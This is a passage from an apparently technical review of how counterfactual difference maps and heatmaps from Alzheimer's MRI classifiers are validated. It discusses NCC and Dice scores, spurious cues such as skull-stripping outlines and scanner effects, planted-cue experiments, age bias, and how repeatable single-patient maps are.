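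The test also examines a different map from the one that Oh and colleagues interpret. It compares the counterfactual map *M*, which records changes in brightness, with the difference between two scans. Oh and colleagues interpret the AD-effect map, which is produced after histogram matching, segmentation, registration and the removal of signs. Each of these steps can add errors, so a good score for *M* does not validate the AD-effect map. Researchers could test the grey-matter maps directly by converting both of a person's real scans to grey matter and using the difference as the reference.

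### Why ICAM's higher scores do not make it better

The ICAM-reg study by Bass and colleagues reports much higher scores for the original ICAM, 0.683 and 0.652 in the two directions. ICAM-reg itself reached 0.655 and 0.611. Neither pair can be ranked against LEAR's scores, because the test was different. Bass and colleagues used 61 people who had progressed from MCI to AD, and they compared the absolute values of the maps within a brain mask.

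These choices clearly affect the scores of methods that all three studies tested. The table gives the scores for MCI and AD, using the AD-to-MCI direction where a study reports the two directions separately. In the Grad-CAM row, the score from Baumgartner and colleagues is for class activation mapping, a closely related method.

| Method | Baumgartner and colleagues (50 people) | *Learn-Explain-Reinforce* (12 people) | Bass and colleagues (61 people) |
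|---|---|---|---|
| VA-GAN | 0.27 | 0.285 | 0.653 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.05 | 0.212 | 0.541 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.215 | 0.321 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.007 | 0.378 |

VA-GAN's score more than doubles in the third study, although the method is the same. In that study, ICAM scores only 0.03 higher than VA-GAN, while scores vary between people by 0.10 for ICAM and 0.14 for VA-GAN. The ranking of the three heatmap methods also changes, with integrated gradients the best in the first study and the worst in the second.

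Taking the absolute values of two maps can raise their NCC considerably. Suppose two maps cover eight voxels, four inside a structure and four along its border. Both maps are zero inside. At the border, one has the values +1, −1, +1, −1 and the other has +1, +1, −1, −1. The direction of change matches at two border voxels and differs at the other two, so the NCC is 0. Taking absolute values makes the maps identical and raises their NCC to 1.

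Real maps can agree in this way too, because brightness changes most easily where tissues meet. The high score for guided backpropagation fits this explanation, since its maps closely resembled an edge detector's output in earlier tests on photographs. The mask can also change the scores. It raises them if a map contains stray changes outside the brain, but can lower them if both maps are blank there, because it excludes a shared blank area that would count as agreement once the maps' signs are removed.

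### Comparing heatmaps with pooled findings

Few people have scans from before and after a change of diagnosis, so other researchers compare maps with the published literature. In *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of convolutional network on ADNI scans from 250 patients and 252 controls. They compared heatmaps from the best network, which was 87% accurate, with a map from a meta-analysis of 77 MRI studies that together reported 773 locations affected by Alzheimer's.

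Their measure was the Dice score, which compares two regions *A* and *B*:

Dice = 2 × (voxels in both *A* and *B*) / (voxels in *A* + voxels in *B*)

The overlap score is 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. Integrated gradients scored 0.55, a version of Grad-CAM that adds finer detail scored 0.54, and layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.50. A map from a support vector machine, a simpler linear classifier, scored 0.36. Wang and colleagues conclude that deep networks learn more meaningful features than linear models.

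The scores are hard to interpret without a baseline because they depend on the sizes of the regions. If two unrelated regions each cover 30% of the brain, their Dice score will be about 0.3. If each covers 5%, it will be about 0.05. A heatmap also has a value at every voxel, so researchers must choose a cut-off before measuring overlap, and the score depends on that choice.

The comparison with the linear model also mixes two different measures. Wang and colleagues used the support vector machine's activation pattern, which shows how strongly each voxel varies with the classifier's output, while the networks' heatmaps show how much each voxel contributed to the output. The gap between 0.36 and 0.55 could come from the measures as well as from the classifiers.

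Integrated gradients ranked first in this test and near the bottom in LEAR's. Part of the reason may be that a meta-analysis describes the average patient, so maps that are similar for everyone can score well. But Bass and colleagues compared maps person by person, and integrated gradients still scored 0.38 to 0.40 after they removed the signs. This makes it more likely that the signs explain the low scores in LEAR's test, since the Dice score doesn't depend on them either.

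### Relevance and hippocampal volume

Hippocampal volume is a simpler check because software can measure it in any scan. If a classifier responds to a shrunken hippocampus, its heatmap should give that region more weight in people with a smaller hippocampus.

Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) introduced this kind of analysis for Alzheimer's in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*. They used 969 ADNI scans from 193 patients and 151 controls, and their network was 88% accurate on a test set of 172 scans from 30 patients and 30 controls. They added up the relevance in each region of a brain atlas. Large regions had high totals simply because they contained more voxels, so they also divided each total by the region's size and compared it with the average for controls.

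In Böhle and colleagues' heatmaps, much of the relevance fell in the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, though the pattern varied widely between patients. They also compared individual heatmaps with hippocampal volume. They caution that the heatmaps depend on the network and on the method's settings, one of which determines how strongly evidence against AD reduces the relevance of nearby areas.

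In *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 663 ADNI scans and tested it on 1,655 people from a later phase of ADNI, an Australian cohort and a German cohort. The AUC was at least 0.91 for AD against controls and about 0.74 for MCI against controls. Relevance in the hippocampus correlated with hippocampal volume at about −0.86, so people with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there.

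This is a strong correlation, but some of it would arise with almost any accurate classifier. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the network's AD score among the voxels. If it always assigned 10% of the score to the hippocampus, whatever the hippocampus looked like, relevance there would still rise as volume fell, because patients have higher AD scores and smaller hippocampi than controls.

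In Dyrba and colleagues' training sample, the hippocampus averaged 6,235 cubic millimetres in controls and 4,834 in AD patients, with standard deviations of 756 and 930. With these figures, a variable indicating only diagnosis would have a correlation of about −0.64 with hippocampal volume. The reported correlation between hippocampal relevance and volume is stronger, at −0.86, so the heatmaps probably contain information about the hippocampus beyond the diagnosis. The evidence would be firmer if the correlation held within patients and controls separately, and if it held for the hippocampus's share of total relevance rather than the amount.

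### A map can match the disease without explaining the classifier

VA-GAN has no classifier to explain, yet its NCC of 0.317 is close to LEAR's 0.366 and well above those of the heatmaps, which come from a classifier. A high NCC therefore shows that a map resembles the changes in patients' brains, but it cannot show how a classifier reaches its decisions.

Results from Bass and colleagues support the same conclusion. VA-GAN and ICAM-reg had almost identical agreement scores, 0.653 and 0.655. But in their ageing test, VA-GAN's redrawn scans rarely changed the output of a separate classifier, while ICAM's usually did. The two tests used different data, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that a map can have the right pattern without being enough to change a label.

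LEAR's scores also do not follow its classifier's accuracy. CN is much harder to distinguish from MCI than from AD, yet LEAR's score from the more diseased label to CN was almost the same for both pairs (0.364 and 0.366). A faithful map of a weak classifier should sometimes disagree with known atrophy. For example, if the classifier relied only on the ventricles, a faithful map would leave the hippocampus blank and score lower.

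In *Learn-Explain-Reinforce*, one participant's first map did not mark the hippocampus, and the paper calls such an explanation "pathologically unreliable". After another round of training changed the classifier, the new map marked the hippocampus, which the paper presents as a better explanation. But the original classifier may not have used the hippocampus in that scan, in which case the first map was correct and had revealed a weakness in the classifier. The researchers could have checked by altering only the hippocampus and seeing whether the original classifier's output changed.

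If researchers discard maps that do not match known atrophy, or adjust a method until its maps match, they remove the evidence that would reveal a faulty classifier.

### Later scans show more than the disease

A person whose diagnosis changes between two scans also ages between them. At the rates of shrinkage given earlier, roughly a third of a patient's hippocampal loss, and half of the loss across the whole brain, would have happened without the disease.

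A counterfactual that changes only the diagnosis should leave out the effects of ageing, but doing so lowers its score on this test. Suppose the disease and ageing produce two uncorrelated patterns of equal strength, and the reference map is their sum. A perfect map of the disease would have an NCC of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with the reference map, so it would rank below a map that mixed in the right amount of ageing, which would score 1.

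Errors in the reference lower the scores in the same way. If the two scans are slightly out of line, subtracting them leaves bright and dark edges along every fold of the cortex. A different scanner changes the contrast between tissues, which is why Baumgartner and colleagues left out people whose two scans came from scanners with different field strengths. If errors like these made up half of the variation in the reference, even a perfect map would be expected to score no more than about 0.71. A score of 0.37 could come from a poor map, a noisy reference or both.

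Scans of people who stayed healthy can help separate these causes. Researchers could subtract the average change in healthy people of the same age over the same number of years from each patient's reference map. They could also compare the CN-to-AD maps with the later scans of people who never developed Alzheimer's. If the scores were about as high for these people as for those who developed the disease, the maps would mostly be showing ageing.

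### Why agreement does not carry over to new findings

Researchers want to use these maps where there is no established pattern of atrophy to compare them with, not only to confirm that the hippocampus shrinks. Oh and colleagues use theirs to propose new biomarkers, such as the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Dyrba and colleagues hope their approach will help tell different kinds of dementia apart where clear clinical criteria are missing.

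A map that is accurate in familiar regions may not be accurate elsewhere. The generator can learn large changes that appear in most patients, such as wide ventricles, and still be unreliable for small changes that appear in only a few. A thermometer that is right at the freezing and boiling points of water is probably right in between because the same mechanism operates over the whole range, but a generator may have no such consistency.

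NCC would hardly register those guesses, because large changes dominate the score. Suppose that a reference map has 1,000 voxels. In 100 of them, around the ventricles and hippocampus, brightness changes by 10 units, up in half and down in the other half. In the remaining 900 it changes by 1 unit, again half up and half down. A generator reproduces the 100 large changes exactly but gets the direction of the small ones right only half the time, as it would by chance. Its score is

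100 × 10² / (100 × 10² + 900 × 1²) = 10,000 / 10,900 ≈ 0.92

Even if all 900 small changes were in the wrong direction, the score would be 0.83. A map can therefore score highly even if it is uninformative about 90% of the brain.

Comparison with a meta-analysis makes the problem worse, because any region missing from the earlier studies counts as an error. If the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were a new biomarker, marking it would still lower the Dice score. Researchers who want to defend a new region as a biomarker should at least report how well the map agrees with later scans in that region alone.

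### What a stronger test would need

A good test of a map uses a change whose location and size are known. Baumgartner and colleagues used artificial squares in blurred noise, which is much simpler than a brain. Arudkar and colleagues came closer to what is needed by planting deformations in real scans. For Alzheimer's, researchers could take scans of healthy people, choose half at random, and erase a little tissue from a region that the disease affects late, such as the occipital cortex. They would then train a classifier to recognise the altered scans and map its decisions. They could repeat this with smaller and smaller changes to find the size at which the map stops showing them. Any change that the map showed in the hippocampus would be a false alarm, even if it looked typical of Alzheimer's.

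The maps also need a control that measures the classifier's contribution. Researchers could randomise the classifier's weights, retrain the generator against this random classifier and recalculate the NCC. If LEAR scored 0.37 with the trained classifier and 0.30 with the random one, most of the agreement would come from the generator's other losses and the anatomy that all brains share. Removing the classification loss, as Oh and colleagues did in 2020, is a weaker control because nothing then pushes the generator to change the scan, whereas a random classifier would still force some change.

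A useful baseline would be a plain group-difference map, which is the average AD scan minus the average CN scan and is the same for everyone. If it matched people's later scans as well as LEAR's individual maps do, LEAR's generator would have added no information about the individual. On chest X-rays, a single average picture located abnormalities better than most heatmaps did. The score tables for LEAR, VA-GAN and ICAM compare these methods only with other explanation methods. Oh and colleagues compared their AD-effect map with a conventional statistical map, but they tested how well each map predicted the diagnosis, not how well it matched later scans.

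To support claims about the disease itself, a map should be compared with a reference that includes the proteins that define the disease. Clinical labels don't always match amyloid status. In Dyrba and colleagues' training sample, amyloid scans were negative for 28 of the 189 people with AD dementia and positive for 77 of the 254 controls. Researchers could check whether a proposed region is smaller in the amyloid-positive patients than in the amyloid-negative ones. With 161 patients in the first group and 28 in the second, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations, so they would need to combine several cohorts to detect smaller differences reliably.

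Agreement with brain tissue examined after death is better and more direct evidence of disease than agreement with more MRI studies, because an error in aligning or segmenting scans could not produce the same pattern under a microscope. *Machine Learning and Novel Biomarkers for the Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* describes a network trained on 417 people from ADNI, and the network's high-risk regions closely matched post-mortem findings. Post-mortem evidence would be most valuable for regions like the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where the proposed damage appears in the counterfactual maps but not in the ordinary comparison of patients and controls.

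## Do the maps expose a classifier that uses the wrong cues?

A difference map can help developers fix a faulty network only if it shows the fault. Some faults in Alzheimer's classifiers come from steps so routine that few people would suspect them.

### The outline left by skull removal

One such step is skull removal. To test its effect, Tinauer and colleagues made eight versions of the same ADNI scans, four with the skull and four without. One version in each set kept the full range of brightness. In the other three, they turned every voxel black or white, depending on whether its brightness exceeded a threshold. This removed the contrast between grey and white matter and left only shapes.

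The researchers trained the same small network up to 30 times on each version, using ten splits of the data and three random starting points. The thresholds in the table are percentages of the typical brightness of white matter.

| Version of the scan | Accuracy with skull | Accuracy without skull |
|---|---|---|
| Full range of brightness | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, threshold 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
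| Black and white, threshold 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, threshold 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Removing the skull raised accuracy in every row. Tinauer and colleagues describe accuracy as stable across these conditions, which is fair only for the scans without skulls.

The second row is the most revealing. At the lowest threshold, a scan without its skull is little more than a white silhouette of the brain, yet the network was 78% accurate on these scans. Its accuracy was almost 16 points lower on the corresponding scans with skulls, which differ only in that no software has cut out the brain.

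The heatmaps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, support this reading. Most of the relevance lay along the edge of the tissue. Heatmaps from the silhouettes correlated at 0.58 with those from ordinary scans without skulls, compared with 0.13 for full scans with skulls. At higher thresholds, the networks also used the ventricles and then the hippocampi.

The team calls this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its questioner. *Pfungst and Clever Hans* (2025), an earlier version of the study, traced the cue to the ADNI dataset. The published version attributes it to removing the skull from the images, which is more worrying because researchers do this with many other datasets too.

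The brain's outline is partly a valid cue, because Alzheimer's shrinks the brain and registration to a template does not fully correct for that. But the outline's exact position also depends on the software that removed the skull, so a hospital with different software could get different diagnoses from the same scans. Researchers could measure this risk by removing one layer of voxels from the surface of healthy brains and counting how many diagnoses change.

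### Different strategies behind similar accuracy

Networks can also reach the same accuracy in different ways, and an average heatmap may hide this. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) sorted individual heatmaps into groups instead of averaging them. The study used R2* maps from 226 scans of 117 patients and 226 scans of 219 controls. These maps record how quickly the MRI signal fades at each voxel, which reflects the amount of iron in grey matter.

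They compared three networks. One trained on whole scans and was 64.2% accurate. Another trained on scans with the skull removed and reached 77.0%. The third also trained on whole scans, but with an extra loss term that encouraged relevance inside the brain, and it reached 75.9%. Accuracy varied by 5 or 6 points between training runs, so the last two networks performed about equally well.

The software made a heatmap for every scan, warped it to a standard brain and reduced its resolution to 2 millimetres. It then linked scans with similar heatmaps, chose the number of groups that gave the cleanest separation, and averaged the heatmaps in each group.

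For the network with the extra loss term, one group contained only patients and had more relevance in the right basal ganglia, deep brain structures where iron often builds up in Alzheimer's. Another was mostly controls and had equal relevance on both sides. The groups from the network trained on images with the skull removed did not match the diagnoses, and its heatmaps suggested that it relied more on the brain's outline and volume.

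This shows that the two networks worked differently, but not that either used the right cues. The patients came from a hospital clinic and the controls from a community study, so any consistent difference between the two sources could also separate the heatmaps. The patients also had about two scans each, while most controls had one, and two similar heatmaps from the same person make a group of patients easier to form.

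The same technique would suit difference maps. If a classifier relied on a scanner artefact in 20 of 400 people, and their maps showed a change of 0.10 at the artefact, the average map would show a change of only 0.005 there, which a reader would probably miss. Grouping the maps first could put those 20 people together and show the full change of 0.10.

### Scanners, sites and repeated scans

Classifiers can also use cues from the scanner. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Networks can often identify the site where a brain MRI scan was made, and the Parkinson's classifier discussed earlier could have used differences between the studies that supplied patients and controls.

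The ADNI sample that Oh and colleagues used combines 822 scans from 1.5-tesla machines with 718 from 3-tesla machines. Magnet strength affects the contrast between tissues, so it would become a cue if one set of scans had a larger share of patients. Tinauer and colleagues used only 3-tesla scans in their skull-removal study, but the scanners came from several manufacturers and were spread across many sites. They warn that scanner effects can persist even after researchers harmonise the images, adjusting them to look as if they came from the same machine.

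Age is easier to handle because researchers know it for every participant. In the skull-removal study, matching brought the average ages to 75.1 for controls and 75.3 for patients. Matching groups by scanner or site works the same way, but it can leave few scans to train on.

A difference map would be a poor way to find leakage, where scans of one person appear in both the training and test data. A network that recognises individual brains uses different features for each person, such as the pattern of folds. The maps for different people would therefore have no region in common, and their average would be a diffuse pattern that could be mistaken for widespread atrophy. Checking the list of participants is faster and more reliable. Oh and colleagues used only each person's first scan, which prevents this kind of overlap between real scans.

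### Whether a difference map would show the cue

Oh and colleagues remove the skull before training, so their classifier could use the brain's outline as a cue. Their generator can change any voxel, so it can redraw that outline. To make a healthy scan look like AD, it could darken the outermost layer of the brain. The discriminator would be unlikely to reject the result, because real patients' scans have similar outlines.

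The raw counterfactual map *M* would then show a thin rim around the brain, but after conversion to grey matter, the missing layer would look like thinning of the cortex. At the generator's reduced resolution, a single layer is at least half the thickness of the cortex. The map would show where the cue is, but a reader would probably take it for a known effect of Alzheimer's. Comparing the map with published atrophy would reinforce that mistake.

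Some other cues disappear during the conversion. Suppose most of the patients' scans came from a machine that makes one side of the head slightly brighter than the other. The generator could add this brightness gradient, and *M* would show it. But segmentation software commonly corrects for such gradients, so the grey-matter map might show only the small anatomical changes that the generator made at the same time. To test how much the gradient mattered to the classifier, a researcher could remove it from the redrawn scan and run the classifier again.

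The skull-removal study offers some reassurance about brightness, because networks trained on scans without skulls did equally well with the full range and with the highest threshold. A network can therefore do without the contrast between grey and white matter, though it may still use that contrast when it is available.

The generator's own losses can also keep a cue out of the map. The smoothness loss mainly discourages faint patterns spread over the whole scan, such as scanner noise. Suppose a classifier treats grainy scans as AD, and the generator adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a uniform image of a million voxels. Neighbouring voxels would then differ by about 0.11 on average. With three pairs of neighbours per voxel, the penalty at the weight that Oh and colleagues used would be

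3,000,000 × 0.113 × 0.000005 ≈ 1.7

Raising the classifier's probability of AD from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the classification loss by 2.2, so the penalty offsets most of that reduction. The penalty would be smaller in a real brain, which already has many differences between neighbours, but the size penalty would add to it. Shrinking the hippocampus may therefore give the generator a lower total loss than adding noise, and the map would then not show that the classifier responds to noise.

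A small, sharp mark adds very little to the smoothness loss. A cube three voxels wide and 5 units brighter than its surroundings adds about 0.001. The discriminator is a greater obstacle to adding such a mark, because it may classify an image as fake if it contains a mark that few real scans have.

Generators can also make a classifier seem to use cues it ignores. *Leveraging Vision Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image Attribute Relationships* (2025) describes networks that recognised a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it, and reports that image-editing models are also prone to such spurious correlations. A generator might therefore add a drain whenever it adds the disease, even when the classifier being explained ignores drains.

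### Planted cues in brain scans

Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, built synthetic brain scans with a planted cue. They deformed one template brain in ways learned from 50 real scans, giving each of 2,002 artificial people a different overall brain shape. They also gave about half of them a "disease", a deformation of the left insula.

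The cue was another local deformation, which the researchers gave to 70% of the diseased group and 30% of the healthy group. They made three datasets with the same artificial people. The first had no cue, the second had the cue in the left putamen, next to the diseased region, and the third had it in the right postcentral gyrus, on the other side of the brain. Because the people were the same, any difference between networks trained on these datasets must come from the cue.

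| Location of the cue | Accuracy | Extra detections in diseased people with the cue | Extra false alarms in healthy people with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 84.8% | | |
| Near the disease | 87.7% | 22.1 points | 20.3 points |
| Far from the disease | 86.8% | 17.4 points | 11.9 points |

The last two columns compare people with and without the cue, after subtracting the small difference found in the dataset with no cue. The cue made the networks slightly more accurate overall but much less fair to healthy people who had it, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the biased networks.

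Reweighing almost removed the problem by giving more weight in training to uncommon combinations, here diseased people without the cue and healthy people with it. Another method trained the network until a new layer could no longer detect the cue from the network's features, but the gaps remained at 12.2 and 15.5 points when the cue was near the disease. Failing to find a cue in a network's features is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use it.

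Stanley and colleagues also made heatmaps with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of a scan. They concluded that such methods can help show how a network uses a cue. But they knew which region to examine, and they did not test counterfactual maps. Their scans would suit such a test because the correct change is known at every voxel. The cue next to the diseased region would be the harder case, since blurring a difference map could merge the two.

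*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that this tool can add only local deformations or simulated brightness artefacts, whereas real scans contain many interacting biases. Success on synthetic scans would be a minimum requirement for an explanation method.

### Planted cues in chest X-rays

Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023) tested counterfactual maps directly in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They added a black dot to the centre of 78% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of the healthy ones, by their own counts, although their text gives 90% for the pneumonia group. A second dataset had real medical devices, such as pacemakers, in 91% of the images with fluid around the lungs and 9% of the healthy ones.

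They trained two classifiers on each dataset. One used ordinary training, which rewards any cue that works for most images. The other used Group-DRO, which also accounts for performance in small subgroups, such as sick people without the dot. They then trained a CycleGAN generator against each classifier and compared the results.

To measure reliance on the cue, they trained a separate network *d* to detect it and calculated

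score = |*d*(*x*) − *d*(*x*′)|

where *x* is the original image and *x*′ the counterfactual. A high score means that the generator added or removed the cue in order to change the diagnosis.

| Measure | Dot, ordinary training | Dot, Group-DRO | Devices, ordinary training | Devices, Group-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original image | 98.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 98.4 |
| Change in the classifier's output | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
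| Reliance on the cue | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

The usual measures of a good counterfactual hardly differ between the classifiers, but the reliance score and the maps both separate them clearly. For the classifier with ordinary training, the generator removed devices from sick patients' images and enlarged the dot in a healthy person's image to make it look diseased. For the classifier trained with Group-DRO, it mostly left the cue alone and changed the lungs.

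This is good evidence that a difference map can expose a faulty classifier. CycleGAN's discriminators cannot explain the large gap between the scores for the two classifiers. They compare redrawn images with real ones from the target group, which could by itself encourage a generator to add or remove the cue, but this was true of the generators trained against both classifiers. The main weakness is that someone has to know about the cue and label it before training *d*. The detector also had an AUC of only 0.82 for real devices.

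*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023), which shares two authors with VA-GAN, reports a broader comparison with less consistent results. The researchers planted three cues in X-rays of enlarged hearts: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines and a slanted strip covering the lower part of the image. They varied the share of diseased training images with the cue from 0 to 100%. At 100%, the classifiers had almost perfect AUCs on test images with the same cue.

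They compared six explanation methods by counting how many of the cue's pixels fell in the top 10% of each map. They used only images where adding the cue changed the diagnosis, so a good map had to mark it. SHAP, which estimates how much each patch of the image contributes to the output, best explained an existing classifier but did poorly on the bright lines. Guided backpropagation gave similar scores whether or not the classifier used the cue.

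The comparison included two counterfactual methods, Gifsplanation and Attri-Net. Gifsplanation, which explains an existing classifier, was not among the best. Attri-Net gave the most balanced results and was the only method that showed the bright lines in a way people could easily understand. It generates a counterfactual map first and then makes its diagnosis from that map, so the classifier cannot use a cue that the map leaves out. LEAR is more like Gifsplanation because it explains a separate classifier after training, so its maps may leave out cues that the classifier uses.

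A later study, *Attri-Net* (2024), planted the text "CXR-ROOM1" in images of enlarged hearts. The text was legible in the network's overall explanation for that diagnosis and faintly visible in the one for fluid in the lungs, which often accompanies an enlarged heart. The text disappeared from the explanations after further training guided the network away from it.

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what they had planted. Adebayo and colleagues tested gradient-based heatmaps on X-rays of hands and knees and found them ineffective at revealing cues that the user does not already suspect. Counterfactual maps may do better with a legible tag or a pacemaker, which anyone would recognise as irrelevant to the disease, but a slightly displaced brain outline would be much harder to recognise.

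When researchers suspect a cue, they can alter it and see whether the diagnosis changes. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) does this with a generator that adds or removes pacemakers and chest drains. Because the researcher chooses what to alter, this avoids the problem of a generator changing the hippocampus instead of a cue that is too hard to draw.

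### Does training on redrawn scans reduce reliance on age?

Oh and colleagues propose that redrawn scans can also correct a classifier that relies on age. In the Gwangju cohort's comparison of MCI with AD, 13% of people aged 60 to 70 had AD, compared with 40% of those aged 80 to 90. The proposal is sensible because if the generator redraws every scan under the other label and these are added to the originals, each age band contains equal numbers of MCI and AD scans, so age no longer predicts the diagnosis in the training data.

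The argument works only if the redrawn brains still look their original age, which Oh and colleagues did not check. They could test this by using a network that estimates age from brain scans and comparing its estimates for each original and its redrawn version.

The table shows LiCoL's precision in separating MCI from AD in each age band. The first two result columns use regions chosen by *t*-test, the first without redrawn scans in the training data and the second with them. The last column uses the regions from the AD-effect map.

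| Cohort and age | People with AD | *t*-test regions | *t*-test regions and redrawn scans | AD-effect regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI, 60–70 | 65 | 69.0% | 78.7% | 83.1% |
| ADNI, 70–80 | 174 | 82.0% | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| ADNI, 80–90 | 101 | 72.7% | 83.2% | 84.9% |
| Gwangju, 60–70 | 19 | 63.4% | 74.5% | 77.8% |
| Gwangju, 70–80 | 53 | 70.2% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| Gwangju, 80–90 | 34 | 57.4% | 76.6% | 79.6% |

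Adding redrawn scans narrowed the gap between the best and worst age bands from 13 points to 8 in ADNI, and from 13 to 4 in Gwangju. This is consistent with the classifier having come to rely less on age.

But precision also depends on how common AD is in each band, so it doesn't show the whole problem. If AD counts as the positive result, the published precision and recall (the share of AD patients detected) imply that in Gwangju, the classifier misdiagnosed AD in about 8% of people with MCI aged 60 to 70 and 45% of those aged 80 to 90. With redrawn scans, the rates fell to about 5% and 19%. Despite this large improvement, the oldest people with MCI were still almost four times as likely as the youngest to be misdiagnosed with AD.

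The figures need checking. With AD-effect regions, recall in ADNI was between 93% and 96% in every age band. These bands include 340 of the 359 people with AD, so overall recall should be at least 88%. But Oh and colleagues report a sensitivity (another name for recall) of only 80% for LiCoL on the same task. The two results must come from different calculations or different test data. If the age bands include people whose scans LiCoL was trained on, the precision figures are too high.

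Redrawn scans create a further risk of leakage, because each one keeps most of the original person's anatomy. The training data must therefore exclude redrawn versions of people in the test set, even if that set contains only real scans, as it did when Oh and colleagues tested LiCoL.

Even if the result were sound, it would apply to LiCoL, not to the frozen network that the difference maps explain, so any reliance on age by that network would still affect the maps.

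The test also lacks a control for the effect of extra training data. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) includes such controls for X-rays in which the view (the position the image was taken from) had become a cue for fluid around the lungs. It compares counterfactual images with duplicates of uncommon cases and with ordinary alterations such as cropping and rotation. Only the counterfactuals kept reliance on the view close to its level in unbiased data. Under the strongest bias, they lowered the measured reliance from 0.593 to 0.115.

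Those counterfactuals changed the cue itself. Uwaeze, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Counterfactual Augmentation for Bias Mitigation*, likewise changed the age and sex shown in chest X-rays while trying to preserve signs of disease. An equivalent test for Alzheimer's would be to redraw each person's scan at several ages with the diagnosis fixed, then count how often the classifier's prediction changes. Running this test before and after training on redrawn scans would show directly whether the classifier had become less dependent on age.

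## Can a map be trusted for one patient?

A researcher can remove much of the random error in difference maps by averaging 400 of them with their signs, but a doctor looking at one patient's map sees the full error. In the earlier example, where everyone loses 0.03 at a voxel and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the signed average shows the loss clearly, but about 27% of patients would get a map that shows a gain of tissue there.

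Averaging over the voxels of a region reduces error less than averaging over people, because neighbouring voxels tend to be wrong in the same direction. A registration error shifts a whole structure, and the final blur spreads errors across neighbouring voxels. If 100 voxels had independent errors, averaging them would reduce the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.005, but with correlated errors the reduction is smaller. Some errors are the same in everyone, such as a generator consistently drawing the ventricles too wide, and neither kind of averaging removes them.

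### Different changes, same diagnosis

Even a map without processing errors may be only one of several that would change the label. In the Parkinson's study by Arudkar and colleagues, changing the midbrain region alone converted 99% of patients' scans, and changing one other region alone converted 79%. At least 78% of the scans could therefore be converted through either region, so two maps with no brain region in common would both correctly explain the diagnosis. The generator returns only one of them, and a doctor cannot tell from it that the other exists.

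The choice can also depend on the random numbers that start a network's training. Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, measured this in the experiment mentioned earlier, which restored grey matter in ADNI patients' maps until a classifier called them healthy. For a patient's map *X*, their algorithm looks for a mask *m*, with values between 0 and 1, that gives

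*X*′ = *mX* + (1 − *m*)

A voxel keeps the patient's own grey matter where *m* is 1 and is filled with grey matter where *m* is 0. The algorithm changes as few voxels as it can, so the mask is a simple kind of counterfactual map.

The researchers compared masks in two ways. They calculated how similarly two masks were spread over 120 brain regions, where 1 means identical. They also applied a mask made for one scan or network to another and recorded the classifier's probability of AD. A low probability means the mask still worked.

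| Masks compared | Regional similarity | Remaining probability of AD |
|---|---|---|
| Same patient, different visits | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Different patients | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Same training data, different random start | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Different training data and random start | 0.65 | 0.78 |

Retraining the network changed the mask more than switching to another patient did. Test accuracy varied little, from 86% to 90% across the five networks trained on different splits of the data. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues concluded that it may not be possible to study individual variation with such methods, at least with samples of this size.

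The comparison is imperfect. The first two rows come from masks for single scans and the last two from masks for whole groups, and the penalties on mask size and roughness were 100 times heavier for single scans. Unlike masks, generators such as LEAR's must also produce a realistic brain, which may make their maps more similar from one training run to the next. But that stability could come from the discriminator, in which case we would learn little about the classifier from it.

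Most other evidence on repeatability concerns group averages. Munroe and colleagues found that 62 of the 75 neuroimaging studies they reviewed did not evaluate the robustness of their explanations, and the other 13 did so only for population-level explanations. One of these compared attention maps from a network trained on ADNI with maps from a network trained on another dataset, and found a correlation of 0.59. Peters and colleagues also compared average maps when they reported a similarity of 0.745 for DBCE. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) describes a comparison of four heatmap methods across identically trained Alzheimer's networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation was the most repeatable, but this comparison also used averages.

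A map's reliability depends on the explanation method as well as the network. *Signal or noise?* trained networks from different random starts on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The average correlation between the networks' attribution maps ranged from 0.29 for one method to 0.82 for another.

No published study appears to have measured how much one patient's counterfactual difference map changes when researchers retrain the classifier, retrain the generator or replace the generator with another design. Testing this would be simple but would take a lot of computing. Researchers could train five classifiers, each with its own generator, make five maps for every patient, and show doctors only the changes that recur. ICAM's variance map doesn't measure this, because it shows variation within one trained network.

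### Repeat scans of the same person

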